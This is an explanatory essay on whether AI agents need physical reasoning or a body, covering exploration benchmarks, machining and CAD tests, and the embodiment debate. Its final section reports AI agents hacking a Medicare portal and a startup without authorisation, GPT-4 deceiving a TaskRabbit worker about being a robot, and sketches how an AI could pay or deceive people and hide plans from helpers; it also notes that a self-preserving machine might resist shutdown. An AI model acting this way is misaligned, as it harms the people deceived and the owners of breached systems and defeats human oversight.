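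People and models also explored differently. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. People reset at least once in every environment, while Claude never reset in 31 of the 43. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as a programmer restarts a program to see whether a bug comes back. The study can't show that resetting more often caused people's higher scores, because it didn't test whether models improved when made to do the same.

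The models also had trouble revising the rules they had learned. In the problems with hidden parts, they sometimes identified that new observations contradicted those rules but used the rules for their prediction anyway. A coding agent with this problem might read an error message showing that a file has moved and keep writing to the old location.

This is better evidence for a general weakness than any ball test, because it concerns learning and updating in a world with invented rules. It is also different from weak intuitive physics, since a model could predict exactly how balls roll and still keep using an outdated rule, or update well on new evidence and still judge speeds poorly.

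More computing didn't reliably raise scores. The average score rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in only 25 of the 43 environments. Warrier and colleagues see this as a sign of limits that scaling alone won't remove. However, with one attempt per problem, a single unlucky run could break a steady rise, and the models differed in more than cost. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models explore much better, but don't show whether they still rely on outdated rules.

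### Does exploration predict better than physics?

Exploration tests probably predict an agent's success better than physics tests do, because an agent in an open-ended environment has to discover which actions are useful and often has to abandon its first idea. A programmer working in an unfamiliar codebase needs both skills but rarely needs to estimate a ball's speed.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in 2026, but that could be because newer models are better in general. A fair test would compare how well exploration scores and physics scores predict which of several equally capable models finish long projects.

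Such a study would need more models than most comparisons include. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of models required for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is roughly

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh(r))².

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Comparing only a handful of leading models could therefore miss even a fairly strong link.

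An experiment could provide stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers could train one copy of a model on physical prediction in a simulator and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then give both the same software projects, unfamiliar games and freelance work. Marcus's view would gain support if the first copy was better than the second at keeping track of files and revising wrong assumptions, without extra practice in either. Zhang and colleagues gave their models extra spatial training, and it didn't improve even their control of a robot arm, which is a reason to expect little effect on software. But that training consisted of questions about pictures, and practice at predicting what happens next might teach something more general.

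If models that lose track of hidden objects in videos forgot changes to a database more often than equally capable models that don't, the two failures would probably share a cause. A useful further test would be to give the agent a written record of its changes. If the record fixed the database errors, the weakness might be general but still do little harm in software, where such a record is easy to keep.

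## A worked case: planning how to machine a metal part

When a model plans how to machine a metal part, a person clamps the metal, starts the machine and watches the cut, so a robot's weak grip or slow controller can't be the reason a plan fails. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype rocket engine parts, has tried one such task on new models since GPT-4 came out. He described the results in April 2025 in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, 2025).

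### The brass part

The part is a brass rod about 51 mm long and 4.8 mm thick. It has fine threads, two flat faces on opposite sides, several small holes, and a hole that runs from side to side near one end. Karvonen gave each model a picture and the dimensions, and asked for a detailed plan to make the part with a lathe and a mill. A lathe spins the metal against a cutting tool, while a mill cuts with a spinning tool. Most machinists in a small workshop would consider the job routine.

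A competent plan specifies what bar to start from, how to grip it at each stage, which cuts to make in what order, and which tool to use for each. It also specifies the surface to measure from, which should be one the machine has already cut, because the rough end of a bar is too uneven for accurate measurement. The plan might also have the machinist leave a small nub of metal at the end and break the part off by hand, since the threads could be damaged if it dropped.

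### Misreading the part

The Anthropic and OpenAI models Karvonen tested, including Claude 3.7 and o1-Pro, never described the part reasonably. They missed the flats or the holes, or added nonexistent holes along the part's length. Gemini 2.5 Pro found most of the features in about one attempt in four, but it always missed the small rounded corners of the flats. Machinists look for these corners because a spinning cutter can't leave a corner tighter than its own radius, which limits the cutters they can use.

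A plan for the wrong shape is useless even if its physical reasoning is sound, so Karvonen judged physical reasoning mainly from the plans by Gemini, which at least sometimes identified the shape correctly.

### Cuts that can't be made

Gemini usually planned to grip one end of the part in a collet block, a holder with a sleeve that tightens around the metal. It would cut the flats and holes at the free end, then turn the block by 90 degrees and drill the cross-hole. But the cross-hole is at the end inside the block, and turning the block doesn't uncover it.

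Another of Gemini's plans called for a square inside corner next to the lathe's grip, where a standard turning tool can't reach. A machinist would use a grooving tool, which is made for such corners, and accept that it may push harder on the metal. Gemini also often chose a spot drill that was too wide. A spot drill makes a small dimple so that the next drill doesn't slide off the curved surface, but the wide one would probably have hit a thicker section of the part before reaching the right place.

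Machinists avoid these mistakes by picturing where the tool, its holder and the grip will be during each cut. OpenAI's o3, which came out soon after the essay, saw the part better but made the same kind of mistake. Its plan was to hold 2.2 inches of the rod inside the grip and then trim the rod to 2.0 inches, which would require cutting inside the grip.

### A rod that bends

A cutting tool pushes on the metal, and a thin rod bends away from it. If a lathe holds a rod at one end and the tool pushes sideways on the other end with force F, the standard formula for the deflection is

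deflection = 64FL³ / (3πEd⁴),

where L is the length, d is the thickness and E is the stiffness of the material, about 100 gigapascals for brass. A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, would move the end of this rod by about 0.17 mm. The tool would then remove too little metal all the way around, leaving the rod about 0.35 mm too thick at that end. The rod can also spring back and forth against the tool, which machinists call chatter, and this leaves a rough surface.

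A common rule is to take special care when a part's length is more than three times its thickness. This part's length is more than ten times its thickness, but Gemini didn't mention the problem unless Karvonen asked. When asked, it suggested supporting the free end with a tailstock, the usual textbook answer. Karvonen thinks this is often a poor choice for such a part, because there is little room for the support and its pressure can bow soft brass.

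Karvonen's own solution is to start with a bar about 19 mm thick and cut it to the final size in a single deep pass. Bending decreases with the fourth power of thickness, so a bar four times as thick bends 256 times less under the same push. The tool starts at the free end and moves towards the grip, so the metal supporting the cut is always thick. With several light passes, which textbooks usually recommend, the last passes would push on a rod that is already thin. Karvonen learned this trick from mentors and has used it several times.

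### Unwritten know-how

Karvonen attributes the failures mainly to a lack of data. Machinists don't write down every consideration behind a setup, because it is quicker to teach a beginner at the machine, and they rarely record what they learn from a bad cut. Programmers don't record all of their reasoning either, but they leave behind code and a history of changes that a model can learn from.

Practice is also harder to provide than in programming. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, while badly applied waterproofing may not cause rot for years. Mistakes are also expensive. Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage while learning, and says a single error can cost hundreds of thousands.

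This explains some of the errors better than others. The trick with the thick bar is a good example of unwritten know-how, but the rule about long, thin parts is widely known. Gemini could discuss tailstocks when asked but failed to recognize when that knowledge applied. Seeing that a holder covers a hole takes no workshop experience, only the ability to keep track of where things are.

Karvonen predicted from these failures that AI would, for a time, automate much office work while leaving many physical jobs largely unaffected. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, who expected nearly all jobs to be automated at about the same time. Karvonen worried that an uneven transition could set workers in automated professions against other workers, and that countries with strong industry, such as China, would gain an advantage. He was unsure how long the gap would last, partly because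 automated AI researchers might find a way to close it.

### Can simulation replace experience?

Some readers of the essay thought developers could fix the problem once they tried. One pointed out that AI models are very good at guessing where a photo was taken because web pages often mention the location, but that few pages discuss the shapes in a picture in any depth. Developers could create this kind of training data by rendering 3D models of parts, whose exact geometry they already know, and pairing each image with a description.

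Karvonen agreed that this might teach models to see parts but doubted it would teach them to make parts. Machinists often complain about engineers who know the formulas and the design software but not what works in a shop, and he expected simulators to produce AI with the same weakness. Another suggestion was to have machinists wear cameras all day. He replied that much of the work depends on touch, since a finger can feel a step of 0.025 mm that wouldn't show on video.

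One reader suspected that the test asked for too much at once. A model failed completely when he had it extract all the tolerances from a technical drawing, but it was about 90% accurate when he asked for one at a time and gave examples. This approach might help with features a model overlooks, but it would help less with the blocked cross-hole, where each step seems fine until you consider how the part was gripped in the step before.

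### Later models on similar tasks

The models Karvonen tested in April 2025 are long out of date. In 2026 he reported that newer ones were somewhat better at seeing the part but showed little or no progress in spatial or mechanical reasoning, and that even Claude Fable 5 was no improvement. DeepSeek V4-Preview spotted both flats, which takes a close look, but then stood the part upright to drill the cross-hole, so the drill would have gone in along the rod instead of across it. Because the test used one part and one judge, it is weak evidence of how models would do on other parts.

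A somewhat broader test gave more mixed results. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, gave models technical drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. A program scored each plan on roughly 30 to 50 points. Models sometimes produced a working plan for the simpler part, but never for the harder one.

These models were good at some things Karvonen's models had struggled with. Andy offered them a bar that was big enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting off the part, and every model avoided it every time. They also usually put the cuts in the right order. But they sometimes forgot to support the free end, or to reset the position readout after trimming the bar, though they had done these steps correctly elsewhere. One such lapse can ruin every later measurement. Even a 2% chance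 of error on each of 40 essential points would spoil more than half of all plans, if the errors were independent. Asking the models to review their work didn't raise scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

Models do much better when they can write code to calculate the cuts. *MillBill* (2026) tested this on 100 parts from a public library, most of which need cutting from more than one side. Each system wrote instructions for a milling machine, and a simulator measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design.

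| System | Surface within 0.1 mm (%) | Surface cut too deep (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9 | 39.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3 | 1.5 |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0 | 0.8 |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4 | 0.5 |

In the MillBill system, ordinary geometry software works out which sides the tools can reach, calculates the tools' paths and checks the result. The language model only revises the choice of operations, tools and cutting speeds. With this software, a model that had done worse than leaving the metal uncut scored higher than GPT-6 Astra, though this was due almost entirely to the software, which scored 97.0% by itself.

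A small error in the wrong place can make a part worthless, so these figures don't mean that 94% or 97% of the parts would be usable. The simulator also leaves out clamping, bending, vibration and collisions with the tool holder, so a plan could get a perfect score even if it gripped the brass rod over its cross-hole or bent it with every pass. *MillBill* shows that software can take over the geometry of cutting, but it doesn't test most of what went wrong in Gemini's plans.

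### Parts that look right

Tests of computer-aided design (CAD), in which engineers build exact 3D models of parts, show a similar gap between shape and function. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra tasks from engineering practice. It classified all 12 parts correctly. But when asked to recognize holes, slots and other features to be machined, it was fully correct on only three of six parts, and it once mistook the outside of a cylinder for a hole. Only one of three sets of drawings for multi-part products led to parts that fit together.

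Astra also had to rebuild 11 existing designs so that an engineer could change their dimensions later. Only four of the rebuilt designs were valid and survived all ten test changes. In one of the others, making a housing deeper filled in its holes. Astra often checked and revised its work, but a revision could make the errors worse.

Older models had more basic problems. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) collected 2,400 design programs from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 1,030 produced a valid solid object, and 58% of those broke at least one stated requirement, such as a minimum wall thickness. Automatic checks of shape can miss such problems. When McCarthy and Perrett (2026) of Autodesk Research compared AI edits of CAD models with those of professional designers, geometric measures didn't correlate strongly with expert ratings. The experts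 rated even the best model, GPT-5.2, far below the designers.

Designing objects with moving parts is harder still. In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models design objects such as a wheelchair from a name and a picture. GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 for keeping parts from overlapping, but only 19 for whether the object worked in a simulation. The other leading models scored about the same.

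Telling the models what the object had to do, and which parts it needed to do it, raised the score for working operation by an average of 12 points. Up to three rounds of revision improved results by only about 2%. The models could evidently use some of this knowledge once someone wrote it down, but often didn't apply it unprompted. That supports Karvonen's point about unwritten know-how. It also suggests that a workshop could partly fix the problem by writing down its rules about thin rods and fragile threads, without waiting for a better model.

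### What the failure predicts

Mistakes like Gemini's are good evidence that a model will plan physical production badly when success depends on how people hold, support and fit the parts. Having a person carry out the plan doesn't remove this limit. An experienced machinist would notice the covered hole before drilling, but if they have to check every line, the plan saves them little time. A beginner might follow the plan and break the tool.

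The evidence for Karvonen's broader forecast is weaker. AI has advanced faster in software than on his brass part, as he expected, but the line between remote and physical work is less clear than the forecast implies. The people who program milling machines often do it at a computer, and *MillBill* automates much of that job in simulation. Whether a computer can easily check the result seems to matter more. If so, AI could automate work on physical objects early where simulators are accurate, and some office work late.

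Factories may also adopt AI slowly for other reasons. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), based on 33 interviews at 28 companies, found that scattered data, security rules and old software held back adoption more than the models' abilities did. It still lists better spatial and physical reasoning among the breakthroughs the industry needs. So if machinists keep their jobs for another decade, that alone won't show that models can't plan their work.

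A bad machining plan is weak evidence of how well a model can write software, where GPT-6 Astra does far better than it does with technical drawings. A bad plan also does not show that the model could never make the part. A fairer test would let the model try its plan in a simulator that includes the grip and the bending of the metal, then revise it. A machinist would then cut the part exactly as the revised plan specifies.

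## Does intelligence need a body?

Karvonen learned machining partly from expensive mistakes and partly from what he could feel with his fingers. A language model has neither source of knowledge. According to the embodiment thesis, this limits it in far more than machining, because no system can reach human-level intelligence without a body that senses and acts on the world. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal add that a body is also the key to demonstrating such intelligence convincingly.

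If intelligence needs a body, mistakes about rolling balls could be early signs of a limit on every AI agent, including those that only handle files. Defenders of this thesis mean different things by it, however.

### Four claims

Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may mean any of these:

- A system needs a body to acquire intelligence, as a baby learns by dropping things.
- It needs a body to understand meaning. A system that has never felt heat wouldn't really know what "hot" means, however well it used the word.
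- It needs a body to plan well, because planning requires knowing what actions will do.
- It needs a body to have goals of its own, because only something that can be hungry or hurt has a reason to want anything.

A body might be necessary for acquiring intelligence but not for using it. The physicist Stephen Hawking, for example, continued working after he lost nearly all movement as an adult. Even if learning required a body, developers could train a model in one robot and then run a million copies of it without bodies.

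The claim about planning is the most directly relevant to agents. The claim about meaning matters only if a poor grasp of meaning leads to poor actions. A program that has never felt heat can still avoid booking Seville in August for a customer who hates hot weather. An agent also needs a goal, but the customer can supply it. Whether a system has goals of its own matters more for whether it would start something nobody asked for.

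### Starting with insects

Most robots of the early 1980s planned their movements from an internal description of the room, which went out of date as soon as someone moved a chair. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots that kept checking their sensors instead. His principle was that "the best model of the world is the world itself" (as recounted in Dreyfus, 2007, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*). Brooks held that higher intelligence depends on being able to perceive and move in a changing environment, so he thought engineers should first build machines with the abilities of simple animals and work upwards.

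This is mainly a claim about how intelligence is acquired, and AI has not developed in the order Brooks proposed. Programs wrote essays and software before robots could reliably clear a table. His own approach also proved hard. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett planned a humanoid robot called Cog that would speak, handle objects and protect itself. Dreyfus writes that it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum, while Dennett said progress was real but slower than expected. Cog was one unfinished project, so it doesn't show that the approach can't work.

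Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this requires a robot. An operating system or a database is a real environment too, and experiments there are cheaper and need less expertise.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, and his brother Stuart used intuitive physics as one of their main examples in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They argued that attempts to write down how liquids and solids behave produce either rules that take common sense to apply or formulas too complex for any child to have in mind. They suggested that there may be no theory to find, and that after years of playing with water and blocks, a child may simply know what to do in many typical cases.

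This argument against programs made of hand-written rules has held up well. It doesn't apply in the same way to neural networks, which learn from examples, but the brothers had a different doubt about those. Any set of examples fits many patterns. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. People mostly agree on which continuation is reasonable. The brothers thought a network might not share this sense of what is reasonable without human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured.

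By 2007, Dreyfus's main concern was relevance. When something in the world changes, a program has to work out which of its stored facts still hold, which is known as the frame problem. A teacher who feels too warm opens a window, and takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the board won't cool the room. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally what matters most is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. Dreyfus thought that people notice such things because the world matters to them in ways that depend on their bodies and needs. He concluded that a program would need a detailed model of a body like ours, and he saw no chance of anyone building one.

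Language models get around this in a way Dreyfus hadn't considered. They learn from text written by people with bodies, which records what those people found relevant. A chatbot can explain why the goldenrod matters even though it has no body. Noticing a relevant detail unprompted is harder, as Gemini's plans for the thin rod showed. Models' trouble dropping outdated rules in AutumnBench also resembles the frame problem.

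Dreyfus identified a real difficulty that affects agents, but it's less clear that having a body would solve it. Hands and balance don't directly help in AutumnBench, and the people who outperformed the models there differ from them in many ways besides having grown up with bodies.

### More than text

The computer scientist Yann LeCun said in an April 2026 lecture that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). LeCun shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models.

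One of his arguments compares amounts of data. In the slides for that lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A typical language model learns from about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. By this count, the child's visual input is slightly larger than the model's training text.

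Two years earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun put the eye's output at 20 million bytes per second and the model's text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which gave the child about 50 times as much data as the model. That lead has nearly disappeared, mostly because he now assumes a tenth as much data from the eye. Bytes are a poor measure of information, since a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives as many as one who watches someone cook. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes on the podcast, suggests that the information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

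Even with better numbers, this argument would only support learning from sight, which doesn't require a body. The video model V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. LeCun doesn't insist on a physical body either. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in "some reality", which could be simulated. According to Wang's slides, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun's 2022 plan for autonomous machines has them learn to act largely by observation, because practice in the real world is expensive and dangerous.

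LeCun's argument about planning is more relevant to agents. He says language-model agents go straight from a situation to an action, with no way to predict what the action will do. A planner would use a world model to predict the results of several possible actions and pick the best. To plan a trip from his office in New York to Paris, for example, it would first decide to go to the airport, then choose between a taxi and a train, and only then work out how to reach the street. LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system while ignoring irrelevant detail. The system could be physical, such as a dinner table, or digital, such as a database.

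### Watching and acting

Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who helped create robots made of living cells, thinks that intelligence needs a body. He told the magazine FARSIGHT that an agent has to be able to "push against the world and have the world push back". Otherwise, he says, AI can't understand cause and effect very well.

The reason is that watching shows which things go together, while acting shows what causes what. Suppose a system watches a kitchen where someone is home half the time. When someone is home, the lamp is on 90% of the time and, independently, the kettle is hot 90% of the time. When nobody is home, both figures are 10%. The lamp is on half the time overall, and when it is on, the chance that the kettle is hot is

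P(hot | lamp on) = (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82.

A system meant to produce hot water might therefore switch on the lamp. But the lamp doesn't heat the kettle, so the chance of hot water would stay at 50%. Statisticians write this probability as P(hot | do(lamp on)), where "do" means that someone switched the lamp on instead of finding it on. A system would soon discover the difference by trying the switch at random times, but if it only watched the lamp and kettle, it might not find it for years.

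An observer who also sees whether anyone is home can get the right answer without touching anything, by averaging over the two cases:

P(hot | do(lamp on)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The difficulty is knowing that the person's presence, and nothing else, has to be accounted for. That knowledge often comes from experiments, but other people can run them.

Text and video record many interventions. Readers can learn what a drug does from a report of a trial that assigned patients at random, even if they have never treated anyone. Everyday records are less reliable. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so hospital notes can make a good drug look deadly. Some interventions also leave no record, like most of the bad cuts that machinists learn from.

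Simulation can supply more practice, since it runs much faster than the real world and nobody gets hurt when a simulated car crashes. But a system that practises in simulation learns the causes and effects that the simulator's designers built in, and FARSIGHT points out that even a bouncing ball is very hard to simulate accurately.

A software agent can run its own experiments. It can change one line of a program, run the tests to see whether the bug is gone, then undo the change and try something else under the same conditions. These experiments are better controlled than almost any in a kitchen. Andrew Philippides, a professor of biorobotics at the University of Sussex, told FARSIGHT that a machine can have "situatedness", meaning it is in an environment and aware of it, and that a body is not important for this.

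The argument from intervention therefore shows that an agent benefits from being able to act, and a body is only one way to do that. What the agent learns is specific to the environment it acts in, so years of experience with databases won't teach it how hard to grip an egg. The agent also has to use its opportunities to experiment, and the models in AutumnBench often didn't.

### Nothing to lose

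Bongard also claims that AI without a body is unsafe. He argues that people's sense of their own fragility affects everything they do. A cyclist, for example, slows down before a blind corner partly because a crash would hurt. A machine with no "skin in the game", he says, doesn't realize that it could be at risk. Bongard wants developers to build robots quickly, so that people can see how frightening they are and put the right checks in place.

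Having a body doesn't by itself make a machine careful. GPT-6 Astra's unsafe movements damaged real robots, but the damage had no consequences for the model. Engineers have to train a robot to avoid damage, and they can use the same method to train a program without a body to avoid deleting files.

Fear for oneself protects others only when both face the same danger. A lorry driver who hits a cyclist will probably not be injured, so self-preservation gives the driver little reason to look out for cyclists. A machine that cared about its own survival might be more cautious, but it might also resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Bongard is right that an agent should consider the consequences of its actions, but for safety it should mainly consider the consequences for other people.

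### Thinking without senses

The best-developed case against the embodiment thesis concerns thought and meaning. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, asks whether a thinker must have had the ability to sense at some time. He counts awareness of one's own body as a sense, and says his arguments work equally well if the thesis is about movement rather than sensing.

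He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental images. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who described a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they don't touch. Avicenna was sure this man would know he existed, but not that he had limbs.

Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine a pure thinker proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and that such a being is therefore possible unless something hidden in the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several such obstacles and finds each more plausible for some thought than for all thought. Some concepts, such as "red", plausibly depend on the senses, but the evidence that all concepts do, including "two", is weak. Some thinking also plausibly depends on the body, but it is much less plausible that all of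 it does.

A pure thinker, one without senses, couldn't fully grasp "red", "painful" or "walking". It could have a mathematical idea of space, but perhaps not ours, which comes partly from perceiving it. It probably couldn't think about Barack Obama either, because nothing would connect it to him. Reading would solve that last problem, since we can think about people we know only from newspapers. Chalmers concludes that language models' lack of senses isn't a good reason to deny that they think, though he doesn't conclude that they do.

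This is a better reply to the claim about meaning than to the claim about acquiring intelligence. Avicenna's man comes into existence fully formed, so his case doesn't show that anyone could learn to think in his condition. Even if such a mind is possible in principle, it may be impossible for any engineer to build.

Chalmers also notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also took images did about equally well on standardized tests such as law exams. Models trained only on text also represent colors and directions internally much as models trained on images do. He expects that if both kinds of model got the same information, one as text and the other as pictures, seeing wouldn't improve answers to written questions. This is a reason to doubt that sight is important for office work, but it doesn't show what a model needs for physical tasks such as catching a falling cup.

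### Blindness and paralysis

Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight as a baby and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. Cases like his rule out the claim that high intelligence requires sight, but they can't show that it doesn't require a body. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, often comes up in this debate. Chalmers points out that she could touch, smell and taste, and that she wasn't born deaf or blind. He knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks such a person would very likely never learn to think.

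According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun accounts for blindness by saying that blind children get their data through touch. This may be right, but it weakens his argument based on the number of bytes unless touch supplies as much data as sight.

Severe paralysis from birth would be a better test of whether learning requires movement, but it is also imperfect, because a child who can't move their arms can still ask someone to drop a spoon again and watch it fall. The child is then intervening in the world through language, much as an AI system does when it instructs a person or a robot. And if a child with no senses at all never learned to think, this might only reflect how human brains develop.

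### What happened to the predictions

Browning and LeCun wrote in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". Their examples, which we can now check, were that language models had a memory of roughly a paragraph and could explain long division but not do it. In 2024, LeCun told Fridman that these models "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan".

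In his April 2026 slides, LeCun accepts that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. By that autumn, the best agents could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert a week. These examples described the models of their time, not a permanent limit.

LeCun can reply that today's systems learn from more than language, since they also train on images and practise tasks for rewards. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he distinguishes a "pure" language model from systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. This reply may keep the 2022 claim defensible, since nobody has shown that text alone is enough. It doesn't support the embodiment thesis, because none of these additions is a body. LeCun also says there that he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text.

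In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), Brooks warned that connecting a robot to a language model would go badly because the model has no way to relate its words to the world. GPT-6 Astra's success with two simulated arms counts against this. Astra takes images as well as text, but it had no robot body to learn with. However, its weakness at precise work fits Brooks's later forecast that today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity despite the huge sums going into them. Brooks (2026) lists the essay with this forecast in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

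Chalmers cites work in which researchers adapted text-trained models to physical action with surprisingly little extra training, and suggests that knowing facts and knowing how to do things may be closely linked in such models. If so, robots should have improved soon after chatbots did, but even robots built on vision-language models are still far worse at handling objects than AI agents are at using software. The simplest explanation is that physical skills need physical practice, and there is little data from such practice. Chalmers can accept this weak version of the embodiment thesis, which doesn't imply that an agent working on a computer needs a body.

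LeCun's best remaining argument is about how quickly people learn. In his interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he defines intelligence as solving problems one hasn't trained for, and he often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. But that teenager has already been awake for about 90,000 hours and spent many of them moving around and watching traffic. A fairer comparison would take a model already trained on a million hours of video and give it 20 hours of practice in a car. If it still couldn't drive, it might need a body while it learns, or just a better way of learning from video.

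## Can an AI without a body be dangerous?

Even if a body would help an AI learn, an AI without one might do great harm with the abilities it already has. Most harm involves a physical step, such as handing over money, doing lab work or firing a weapon. Machines on a network can take that step for the AI, and so can people whom it pays or deceives, or who want the same result. Weak physical reasoning makes an AI safer only if nothing and nobody else can supply the missing skill.

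### Attacks on computer systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, part of Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government revealed the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as the government knew then, the agent had not accessed any personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). The agent may also have accessed three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

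ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports Albanese's complaint that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach. Emails and texts show delays in Canberra too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* describes a separate case in which an OpenAI agent reached the open web during a test and hacked a startup.

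Neither attack had a physical step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is still poor at precise work with robot arms, so a company's agents can break into computers even if its models handle objects badly. The two incidents show that agents can get into systems without authorization, but not that they could cause a disaster once inside.

An attack on a computer can also have physical effects if the computer controls machinery. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by operating the grid's switches remotely. Power returned within hours, partly because crews drove to the substations and worked the switches by hand. Lasting damage requires knowing how the equipment breaks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, took years of planning and detailed knowledge of the machines. This is a kind of physical knowledge, but people can get it from manuals,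 engineers and test equipment, and it has little to do with predicting where a ball will roll.

### Persuasion and fraud

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of colleagues. The employee and the banks carried out every step of the transfer.

Models can also change people's minds with text alone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model was arguing for the truth, so the result doesn't show that it would be as good at convincing people of lies.

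A model needs hardly any physical reasoning to get money from people through messages. It also doesn't have to be especially persuasive, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. If one message in 10,000 brought in $1,000, ten million messages would bring in $1 million, which the model could use to pay for physical work.

### Paying or deceiving people to act

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. The testers helped with some of the steps, but GPT-4 got a stranger to do the perceptual task it couldn't do itself.

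Plans that involve more people are harder to keep secret. If a plan needs 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and going to the police, the chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 people, it is less than 1%.

An AI could reduce this risk by giving each person a small, harmless-looking job, but then none of them would understand the plan well enough to correct its mistakes. For example, a machinist who doesn't know what a part is for may drill a hole where the drawing shows it without noticing that it's in the wrong place. The more an AI hides from its helpers, the more physical details it has to get right by itself, so weak physical reasoning limits secret projects more than open ones.

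### Helping someone build a weapon

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid what country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people want such help. How much the help would achieve depends partly on their lab work, which a chatbot can't do for them.

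*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little lab experience. The participants worked in a real laboratory from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

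Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%), but the difference could be due to chance. They also got further on average, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

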